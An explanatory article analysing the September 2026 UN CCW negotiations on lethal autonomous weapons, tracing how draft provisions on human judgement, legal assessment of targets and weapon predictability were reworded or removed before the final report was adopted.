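# The removal of human verification of AI-selected targets from the September 2026 UN draft on autonomous weapons

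## The Geneva talks and the weapons they concern

On 26 September 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a United Nations draft on lethal autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva earlier that month. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), an account of the *Post* story by the Ukrainian outlet NV, says one of the deleted provisions required a human to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The states present adopted the remaining text, a non-binding report with recommendations, on the night of 4 to 5 September.

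### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can find and attack a target without human involvement. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition, so the Geneva negotiators settled for a looser "characterization". The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the negotiating draft as of 18 December 2025, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

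The three verbs describe successive steps. The system picks out possible targets, usually by comparing sensor data with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature or the shape of a vehicle. It then chooses one and attacks it. None of these steps has to involve artificial intelligence, as Chile's delegate pointed out on 31 August, the first day of the final session. The remark appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

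States disagreed over whether a weapon should have to "identify" targets, as well as "select and engage" them, to fall under any future rules. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to require all three steps. They warned that without "identify" the text would cover guided missiles. Most other states, among them New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate condition could only make the category narrower. The chair put "identify" back beside "select and engage" when he revised the text for 2026, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recorded.

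In the last week, delegations argued over whether to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, or components that "can" do so. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more closely to those functions. The United Kingdom wanted "can", and Germany, Norway, Canada and Japan agreed, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The word "can" plainly covers a weapon that its maker sells as human-operated but that is able to run alone, whereas "to" leaves room for dispute about the weapon's purpose. China had gone further and asked for a reference to systems designed to kill people. On 4 September the chair read his understanding of the outcome into the record. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description and that the purpose a system was designed for does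 not count.

States also disagreed over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it because it is in the group's mandate and title. Most states replied that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon. The compromise was a sub-paragraph under which a system still counts as a LAWS even if an army can use it only to wreck objects or injure people.

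### Two neighbouring kinds of system

The draft excludes the many weapons that steer themselves to a target a person has already chosen. By the last session, its paragraph 25 excluded a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Norway's delegate gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. The draft does not cover a missile fired at that convoy, even if its guidance is advanced.

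A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person specifies only the kind of target. Pakistan described the standard case, in which a munition is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, and selects what to hit and when. A person has approved a target profile, and the munition finds objects that match it.

Delegations spent much of the week on the distinction between the two cases, which is harder to draw than it looks. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had called the characterisation "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. Its delegate now worried that "specific group of targets" could come to mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. An army could then send out a tank-hunting drone, say that it had chosen the group "tanks", and avoid the rules altogether. In a statement on 4 September,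 the chair rejected that reading, at least on the record. Under the statement, a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects within which the system makes its own choice does not, so such a system still falls under the characterisation.

Brazil raised a harder problem, the time between launch and attack. An operator who launches a fire-and-forget missile knows roughly what it will meet, because it flies only briefly. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds its target, might search for hours or even days, and the scene on the ground can change completely in that time. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if humans also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance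 when one will go off. It argued that a test based on the moment of engagement would pull many old, non-autonomous weapons into the category. The understandings the chair read out on 4 September do not mention time.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for humans, who then decide whether to strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a *Post* report that US forces found almost 1,000 targets with the help of Anthropic's chatbot on the first day of the war with Iran. Such a program may do much of the identifying and some of the selecting, but it does not fire weapons. France's delegate told the meeting that the characterisation leaves out systems with autonomy in only one part of the process. The Geneva text therefore does not regulate a chatbot that proposes targets, even though it raises many of the same worries.

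This makes the press description of the deleted provision puzzling. NV describes humans verifying targets that AI has identified. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes humans reviewing military targets determined by an AI system before any strike. Both accounts relay the same newspaper story, and both descriptions fit a decision-support system, where a person checks the machine's proposed targets before anyone attacks, better than an autonomous weapon. A LAWS, as the drafts describe it, does not wait for a person between selecting a target and engaging it. People can still check things beforehand, such as the target profile, the area, the length of the mission and whether civilians are likely to be there. But requiring a human to confirm each target just before the strike would come close to prohibiting the weapon from operating as a LAWS.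 Whether the drafts contained such a requirement depends on their passages about human judgement and control.

### The convention, the group and the rolling text

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties. Since 2017 they have left autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group consists of state delegations rather than a panel of specialists, and the delegates include diplomats, military officers and government lawyers. The Red Cross, campaign groups and states outside the treaty can attend and speak but have no part in the decision.

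In 2023 the parties gave the group a three-year mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". The wording is deliberately vague. "Elements" are the possible contents of future rules, and the "instrument" could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something else, so states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't could both accept the mandate. When the chair opened the last session, he told delegates to fulfil that mandate, "nothing less, but also nothing more".

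The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a rolling text during the second session of 2024. This was a single document combining states' proposals so far, which he revised as the talks went on. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the later versions. A draft dated 5 June 2026 followed the December 2025 version, and the chair included the June draft in a draft final report that went out on 7 July. He circulated further suggestions in August and a revised draft report on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. By then the group had held almost all of its 30 days of formal meetings, spread over three years.

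The rolling text has two tiers. It prohibits the use of some autonomous weapons outright and sets conditions for the rest. In both tiers the main yardstick is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, and the text keeps returning to three of its principles:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
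- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes a duty to verify that the target is a lawful one.

A weapon that cannot meet these demands is already unlawful to use, as UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 reaffirmed in December 2025 for all weapons, including autonomous ones. Autonomy adds the question of who makes the judgements. The GGE on LAWS wrote in the December draft that IHL places its duties "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". A sensor can register the outline of a truck, but under the law a commander is expected to judge whether hitting it is worth the likely harm to people in the market next to it. With an autonomous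 weapon, the commander may have to make that judgement hours earlier, before anyone has seen the truck.

The delegates regarded the text as non-binding. France reminded the others on 3 September that it was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The next afternoon, Turkey put on record that it would join consensus only on the understanding that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor expand existing ones. In its final report, the group asks the CCW's Review Conference in November to endorse the elements and to decide, again by consensus, how the group should continue.

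### How one state can stop a text

The GGE adopts a text only when no delegation objects to it, so a single objection can block a paragraph whether it has ten supporters or 120. The chair can then reword the passage, drop it, or risk losing the whole report. The December draft opens by warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state unhappy with one paragraph can keep all the others provisional. States can use the same power over procedure. On 31 August Russia agreed to confirm the meeting's rules only on condition that non-governmental groups did not "politicise" the work or accuse states of anything. Its delegate said the confirmation would lapse if they did.

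Individual great powers can block a decision in the CCW, as Creutz (2026) observes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, so the size of a majority matters little. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half its membership, which might have been enough if the CCW voted by simple majority. An earlier push for a ban also failed this way in December 2021, against opposition from several states, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, as Kahn (2021) described in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*.

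Unlike the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of individual states. In 2025 it passed one on military AI even though the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In Geneva, any one of those five that was a party to the CCW could have blocked it.

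Formally, the rule gave every state the same power in September: Austria or Brazil could have refused a weak report just as the United States or Russia could have refused a strong one. But a threat to walk away is strongest when it comes from the state that loses least if the talks produce nothing. The following week, Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government with that view can accept having no agreed text, which was the worst available result for states that had spent ten years trying to get rules written down. That result looked like a real possibility on 4 September, when Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for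 Reuters that the two powers' opposition had put any agreement in doubt.

The consensus rule also shaped the outcome of the Review Conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose author works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and after midnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three on Saturday morning both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which allows any one of them to block the result.

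## What the drafts said about human checks on targets

None of the drafts up to 3 September 2026 required a human to approve each target before an autonomous weapon struck it. They did contain a looser measure, under which a human would assess the legal obligations involved in using the weapon. The press reports most probably refer to this measure.

News reports describe the human check differently. NV describes humans verifying targets, while IANS mentions a requirement to "review targets selected by artificial intelligence". *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, uses the broader phrase "human review" in its headline. Tan lists the human review after two other deletions, a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and a reference to ethics. Tan quotes those two adjectives but only paraphrases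 the review. According to NV, the *Post* had seen documents, so the paraphrase is presumably based on a real passage, which would be in the drafts.

Paragraph numbers changed with almost every version. The table follows three provisions through the five texts.

| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | July draft report | August suggestions | 3 September draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General need for human judgement and control | Box III, 6 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 35 |
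| Assessment of legal obligations by a human | Box III, 7A | 12A | 36(a) | 38(a) | 37 |
| Predictability and reliability | none | 15C | 39(c) | 40(c) | 39 |

### The wording from December to July

The third part, or "box", of the GGE on LAWS's December draft covers the human role. Paragraph 6 states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of a LAWS to comply with international law. Paragraph 7 recommends five measures for achieving this. The first, 7A, is that states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This assessment should cover, in particular, the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Paragraph 7A also calls for due regard to ethical considerations.

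Paragraph 7A stops short of a rule on checking targets. Under it, a human assesses legal obligations, and identification and selection are covered only in terms of their effects. The paragraph sets no time for the assessment and does not tie it to a particular target. The December draft does not contain the words "verify" or "artificial intelligence".

Paragraph 7 was also only a recommendation, since it uses "should", whereas the draft's later passage on individual accountability uses "must". The chair had just moved the concept of human judgement and control from Box II, which restates existing law, to Box III, which covers matters specific to LAWS. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) recorded the move, along with a request from some observers that the text require human judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, which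 are selecting and attacking targets.

At the March session the United States would not accept the term "human control". It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). "Care" describes how conscientiously a person acts, and someone can launch a weapon with great care but have no means of restraining it afterwards.

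The June draft kept both human control and the legal assessment. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, quotes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published six days before the last session opened. Paragraph 12 called for human judgement and control at a level suited to the operational context and the system, and paragraph 12A repeated the December phrase about assessment by a human.

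The same material became paragraph 36 of the July draft report, which listed four measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, summarises them. A responsible chain of command would ensure that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. There would be limits on such things as scale, target type, time and space. Only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters, and it would be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted all four measures kept and had reason to describe them generously, but its summary does not include approval of individual targets.

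However, the July report also specified that human judgement and control "does not imply constant direct human control".

### The chair's August suggestions

On 11 August the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" in this package to "control and human judgement", because some delegations had told him that placing "human" directly before "control" caused ambiguity. To balance this change, he proposed adding a sentence saying that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use will comply with IHL. Israel's delegate read the sentence out on the afternoon of 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

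The new sentence was firmer about human decision-making than the phrase in 7A. It meant that a person had to reach a conclusion about legality, whereas under the older text somebody should assess the obligations. The chair explained that indirect control was permissible only on that condition. He avoided "must" and "should", so the sentence read as a description of how things are done, and he presented it and the new word order as a single package.

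Israel objected that the condition could require a human determination "in each specific use" of a weapon, which would contradict the idea of indirect control. The United States accepted that people must make certain judgements in good faith. But according to the UN transcript of the morning meeting, the US delegate said that existing law does not require a specific determination of legal compliance and that making one is not always possible in practice.

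Other delegations thought the sentence required too little. Pakistan's delegate disliked the word "provided", saying that a state could satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that using a system would be lawful, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway read the sentence as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough. Its delegate said that this is sometimes true, but that the legal duty of constant care can require people to reassess when circumstances change.

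Ireland proposed a replacement that would require humans, however they exercised control, to retain the judgement needed to determine that the effects will comply with IHL and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent one decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and proposed deleting "throughout the operation of the system".

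The delegates disagreed about whether one human judgement before launch is enough or whether people must also be able to revise it later. Hardly anyone argued for requiring people to approve each target. Ireland's text, which Panama, Pakistan and Colombia among others supported, repeated that it did not imply constant direct human control. Stop Killer Robots told the meeting the same about what it calls meaningful human control. Sri Lanka's delegate went further, calling the word "indirectly" a loophole that would let machines attack without active real-time supervision, though she also acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts to bridge the gap.

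The August text still included the legal assessment by a human, now in paragraph 38(a), which also drew objections. Israel found the mixture of legal assessment, ethics and chain of command confusing and wanted to keep only the first part, on the chain of command. China asked to delete everything after "in particular", which would have removed the reference to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The United States said the assessment did not follow logically from the chain of command and proposed a separate item on "assessments of the anticipated effects" of using the weapon, including expected harm to civilians. It did not specify that a human would make those assessments, although it referred to a "responsible chain of human command and control" in a companion item.

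### The draft of 3 September

The revised draft report of 3 September renumbered the package as paragraphs 34 to 37. Introducing it that morning, the chair said that paragraph 35, on control and human judgement, reflected the previous evening's informal discussion and that some delegations still had concerns about it. He had also split one of the measures in paragraph 37 in two. He made its opening a separate item because some delegations had told him it was the part that mattered. He kept the rest as a new item because, according to the United Nations transcript, "this language remains an essential measure for many".

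The measure he split was almost certainly the one on the chain of command and the legal assessment. Israel had asked to split it between those two subjects, and the United States had questioned the link between them. The rule on mission parameters also moved from (c) to (d), so the extra item must have come before it.

If that is right, the draft still included the legal assessment by a human on the second-to-last day of the session, but now as a separate item. Delegations could delete it without changing the reference to the chain of command, which the United States had said it could accept in this list. The chair left paragraphs 34 to 37 out of the afternoon's public reading and sent them to informal talks that night, and the reported deletions followed.

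### Limits on the weapon after launch

The remaining safeguards restrict what a LAWS can do when no human is choosing its targets. Under December's 7B, the people responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out on its own.

The limit on the number of engagements comes closest to human approval of strikes. Norway described it as a cap on what the weapon may do before somebody has to reauthorise it. With a cap of one, an operator would have to authorise every attack, even though the weapon would still pick the target. The chair removed the reference in August. He said the text already mentioned the scale of the operation, and there was no consensus on whether it needed the number of engagements as well. Turkey had argued that such a number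 makes little sense when several platforms operate together, and Italy feared that a cap would lead armies to field more systems. Ireland, Portugal, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted the reference restored.

Another limit had disappeared by July. December's 7E would have kept LAWS within a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore the restriction in a stricter form, covering only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but could be back in ordinary service by the time an autonomous weapon hits it. A weapon confined to tanks is much less likely to hit something that has returned to civilian use.

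Mission parameters are the settings a person gives the weapon, such as its area of operation and what it may attack. Under December's 7C, the system should not be able to change them "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. In August the chair worded the exception as "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, even an employee of the manufacturer, and asked to specify a person operating the system. Turkey worried that a weapon cut off from its operator by jamming might have to adapt to defend itself or finish its mission. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. By 3 September the rule covered "material" modifications, a word the chair considered more precise than "substantially".

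Under 7D, users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. China preferred that such capabilities be designed into the weapon "as needed". The United States proposed that states neutralise a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose they activated it for.

The December draft omitted the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and some observers complained about that in January, according to Acheson. The requirement was back by June. The Lieber Institute essay reports that paragraph 15C required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August the chair dropped "adequate" and extended the requirement to the weapon's effects. Russia protested on 2 September that nobody had defined these concepts or shown how they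 would work in practice.

In its answer at the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript, Pakistan linked this requirement to the human role. People must be able to anticipate a weapon's behaviour to determine in advance that an attack will be lawful, and their determination means little unless the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated. Traceability and explainability help investigators establish afterwards what happened and who is accountable. On this argument, if a draft kept the human determination but dropped predictability, people would have no sound basis for the judgement they had to make.

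The drafts also recommended legal reviews of new weapons, realistic testing, operator training, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation still voiced support for the provisions on legal reviews, reliability, predictability and bias after the 3 September draft came out.

The measures on the human role mentioned ethics only briefly, in the closing words of 7A. The United Arab Emirates asked for the text to distinguish clearly between ethical considerations and legal duties, so that nobody could read the ethical considerations as new obligations.

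### Which provision the press reports describe

The legal assessment by a human best matches the human review that Tan describes. It is the only measure that places a person's assessment next to the identification and selection of targets. It also shared a sentence with the reference to ethics, at least until the chair's split, and Tan mentions ethics immediately before the human review. Three of the most powerful military states in the room had asked to shorten or replace it or, in China's case, to delete the part about targets. A journalist explaining "assessment of legal obligations by a human" to the general public might well have written that humans must review the targets.

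The rule on mission parameters is a weaker candidate because it requires human authorisation only when a weapon departs from its instructions. If a weapon sent to destroy radars proposed to attack trucks as well, a person would have to agree, but the rule would not require anyone to check its attacks on radars. That agreement could loosely be called a human check on a target chosen by a machine, and Human Rights Watch's summary of the rule does contain the word "target".

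The chair's August sentence about what humans "determine" comes closer than 7A to the timing in the press reports, because it required a person to reach a conclusion before the strike, based on the attack's anticipated effects. But it concerned the legality of using the weapon and did not mention identifying or selecting targets. Negotiators also reworked that paragraph during the week, which makes it harder to treat the sentence as a single provision that somebody then removed.

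Tan also reports that the *Post* compared the deleted passages with a 2023 Pentagon directive, which Tan describes as requiring human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. That check applies to the weapon system, so the newspaper may have used "review" to mean human judgement in a fairly broad sense. The *Post* was therefore probably referring to the legal assessment, but this is not proven. Whichever passage it meant, "verify AI-identified targets before a strike" describes a more specific duty than any of these drafts contained.

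### Three readings of one launch

People can still interpret the clause in different ways. The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is an example. According to the Lieber Institute essay, a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles and listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon breaks off the attack.

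The press description suggests that a human approves each target. If so, the operator would have to stay in contact with the Harpy after launch. Each time the Harpy found a match, it would send back the signal and location and wait. The operator would check that this was the right radar, consider who was nearby, and approve or reject the attack. If the connection were jammed, the Harpy would not attack, and a radar might fall silent while the operator was deciding. A Harpy used this way would arguably fall under the exclusion in paragraph 25 and so would not be a LAWS.

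On another reading, a human judges the legality of the attack in advance, so most of the operator's work comes before launch. They would have to know which radars are in the library, how close a match the weapon requires, and what else is in the area, for example whether an air-defence unit has parked beside a hospital. They would set the boundaries and the flight time, and launch only if satisfied that any strike the Harpy might make within those limits would be lawful. Nobody would have to look at the particular radar it found. Norway and Ireland would add that if the situation changed, for example because refugees moved into the area, the operator should reassess and have some means of acting on the new judgement.

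Sari prefers a reading in which a human is accountable for an assessment that a machine has partly made. The Harpy would collect the signals and decide whether the match was good enough. Before launch, the commander would need sound reasons to rely on it for that task, such as test results from similar conditions, and would have to use it within the limits those tests support. The commander would not have to independently assess every radar it might find. If it hit the wrong target, the commander would have to account for the decision to rely on it, which would require a record of what the weapon had sensed and why it attacked.

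The words "assessment of legal obligations by a human" most naturally mean that a person does the assessing, which supports reading 7A as requiring judgement in advance. The layout of the December draft also supports this reading. Box V, a separate part, already made states and individuals responsible for their decisions about LAWS and ruled out transferring that responsibility to machines. If 7A meant only that someone must answer for the result, it added little to Box V. The verb "ensuring" leaves some room for Sari's view, since a commander can ensure that an assessment takes place without carrying out every step of it.

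## How the wording was removed in the last days of the talks

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, the draft report still had four paragraphs on the human role, most probably including the assessment of legal obligations by a human. The group adopted its final report less than two days later. Before then, delegates did most of their work on these paragraphs in informal meetings without cameras. The evidence of what happened there comes from a few short public exchanges, the accounts of people in or near the room, and descriptions of the resulting text.

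### The open debate, Monday to Wednesday

The group spent Monday and much of Tuesday morning on the characterisation of a LAWS before discussing the human role. The chair had offered the new word order, "control and human judgement", in return for a sentence stating that human beings exercise the control.

Few delegations liked the new word order. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Portugal's delegate warned that people might take it to mean that control could operate "without a human in the loop". Egypt argued that judgement must come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision. It warned that if control came first, an army might treat a system as compliant merely because it had technical safeguards. Egypt would rather admit that more work was needed than adopt language without substance. South Africa, Cuba, Brazil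 and Germany also preferred the old order. South Korea welcomed the new one and India was comfortable with it. The United States pointed out that the group had never agreed on the term "human control".

Most of the critics were still willing to compromise. Spain could accept the change if the sentence about human beings exercising control stayed in. Mexico could accept it together with Ireland's stronger replacement for that sentence, and Germany cared more about the paragraphs' content than about the word order. Because these concessions were conditional, what happened to the rest of the package mattered more than the word order.

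Delegations also disagreed about which body of law the paragraphs should refer to. The chair's August text required states to use LAWS in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Turkey and Russia wanted to mention IHL alone. The United States feared that the wider phrase would give control and judgement a legal status they did not have, so it proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", from the CCW's preamble. South Korea and India liked this, and Switzerland and Peru were open to it. Brazil, Chile, Austria and Ireland wanted to keep the wider reference.

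On Wednesday the group discussed testing, bias and accountability. According to that afternoon's United Nations transcript, some delegations were already proposing to delete whole paragraphs, which Ukraine said it would find hard to support. The argument over predictability and explainability was partly about how much of each to require, and Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom suggested dropping "traceable" because it thought "explainable" had much the same meaning. Ukraine thought requiring predictability and reliability was common sense, because any responsible user would want a reliable weapon.

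### Thursday's draft and the informal talks

The revised draft of 3 September already contained two cuts like those that later drew complaints. The chair had removed the old paragraph 34, which Austria's delegate said had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the meeting that some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, that "should" might weaken existing obligations, and that states could return to the matter in future negotiations. He had also brought the paragraph on lawful use into line with the CCW's preamble, much as the United States had asked.

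The first reactions, just after half past twelve, were mostly favourable. South Korea, Canada and France could accept the text as it stood, and Japan and Australia broadly supported it. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could jeopardise the whole package. Brazil said much the same. Belgium found the draft far from perfect and said that it could only be built up from there.

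Neither Russia nor the United States publicly called for large deletions at this point. Russia called the draft "another step in the right direction", but wanted to fine-tune several points and had not yet studied the new wording. The US delegate thought the draft dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation and was robust enough to move the discussion forward. The delegate described the remaining work as "really a technical exercise" to ensure that the text stated legal principles accurately and clearly marked anything that was not a legal principle. The United States had already said that control and human judgement were not legal standards, so this exercise could affect most of the package. The chair agreed that the law had to be right, but warned in French against too much zeal.

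Before inviting these first reactions, the chair had announced that the afternoon's paragraph-by-paragraph reading would skip paragraph 25 and paragraphs 34 to 37. Delegates would discuss the four paragraphs on the human role in an informal meeting that evening. He said they had so far discussed only the central paragraph informally and now needed to consider the package as a whole. He had also planned informal evening talks for Tuesday and Wednesday, so he did not introduce them just for these deletions. But Thursday's reading left no public record of states debating the new version line by line.

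### Friday and the stopped clock

UNODA's list of meetings shows no formal session on Friday morning. That day Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, citing two diplomatic sources, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. One source said the window for an agreement was shrinking, and another warned that time might run out and key provisions could be cut. The section on human judgement and control was among the parts still under debate.

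Two diplomats also told Reuters that Washington had formally asked at least six governments to back its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States wanted consensus. That is plausible, because a state can block a text in the CCW without allies. Support from other governments is more useful for bringing an agreed text closer to a state's own position, although it also makes a refusal look less isolated. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

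In a short public session on Friday afternoon, the chair read out his understandings on paragraph 25. Turkey delivered the statement it had prepared for the adoption, because that would have to wait. The chair then stopped the clock and asked delegations to return at half past seven to finalise and adopt the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that officially extends the last day until the meeting ends. The group's last scheduled meeting day was 4 September.

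This is why the sources give two dates for the adoption. The chair told the preparatory meeting the following week that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September, according to that meeting's UN transcript. Human Rights Watch goes by the actual time and says the group's meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

According to a notice on the United Nations page for Friday afternoon, the recording was cut from three hours and 14 minutes to nine minutes. The cut probably removed waiting time, not debate, because the transcript comes from the longer version and contains only the chair's remarks, Turkey's statement and the suspension.

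### The *Post*'s account of the closed session

*The Washington Post* published its account three weeks later, on 26 September. NV reports that the account drew on three sources familiar with the negotiations and on documents the newspaper had reviewed. US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours with the cameras off. IANS reports that this was on the final day and that civil society observers had been asked to leave. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

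Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers. NV quotes the *Post* as calling this nearly twice the "diplomatic presence" of other delegations, while IANS, which does not quote the passage directly, compares it with the number of legal experts that many other countries sent. The *Post* also wrote that the changes came so quickly that smaller delegations "were left dizzied". A large legal team can redraft several paragraphs at once, while a small delegation may still be working out what the previous change means.

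The 15 hours fit the timetable, since talks that began at about ten on Friday morning would have reached 15 hours at about one on Saturday morning. But the paragraphs on the human role had gone to informal talks on Thursday evening, so delegates may have agreed to some of the changes before the 15 hours began.

Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, 2026). If observers had to leave, she was relying on what others told her or on a comparison of texts. Austria had a seat in the talks as a party to the CCW. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs were gone and that far-reaching changes had been "brought to the table by a few delegations at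 last minute". The delegate did not name those delegations.

Reuters published its report about late deletions on Friday, before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But some of its anonymous diplomats may also be among the *Post*'s three sources.

### The adopted report beside the draft of 3 September

The adopted text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair and Human Rights Watch described the adopted text over the following days, and Turkey's statement on Friday afternoon referred to a nearly final version. The table compares these descriptions with Thursday's draft. The lettering of items (a) to (c) is inferred from the chair's introduction.

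| Subject | Draft of 3 September | Later descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Law governing use | 34, in line with the CCW preamble | The chair speaks of "international law applicable in armed conflict"; Human Rights Watch reports IHL only |
| Need for control and human judgement | 35 | Kept |
| How people exercise them | 36 | Kept in some form |
| Responsible chain of command | 37(a) | No reported deletion |
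| Assessment of legal obligations by a human | 37(b) | NV reports that human verification of targets went; not on the Human Rights Watch list |
| Ethical considerations | 37(b) | Deleted |
| Limits on such things as target types, time and area | 37(c) | No reported deletion |
| Human authorisation of changes to mission parameters | 37(d) | Still there on Friday afternoon, as 36(d) |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | 39 | Deleted; people must still be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |

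The new word order, "control and human judgement", survived, and both the chair and Turkey use it. Human Rights Watch and IANS instead write that the report requires human control and judgement, which would include the term "human control" that the United States had rejected. Spain had made its agreement conditional on a sentence that was supposed to balance the change, but none of these accounts mentions that sentence. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control at every phase.

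The two descriptions of the governing law differ slightly, because "international law applicable in armed conflict" can include rules from outside IHL. Human Rights Watch may have simplified the wording or may be describing another passage. In either case, the narrowing began publicly, with the US proposal on Tuesday and the chair's draft on Thursday.

On predictability, the group seems to have kept the opening of the paragraph and cut the specific terms. In Thursday's draft, the chair had changed the requirement to "can be understood", because nobody can guarantee that people actually understand. In his later summary, he said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS can be understood. This covers part of what predictability meant, since people can hardly understand a weapon's likely effects if they cannot anticipate its behaviour.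 It does not cover reliability, because a commander may understand that a weapon often fails.

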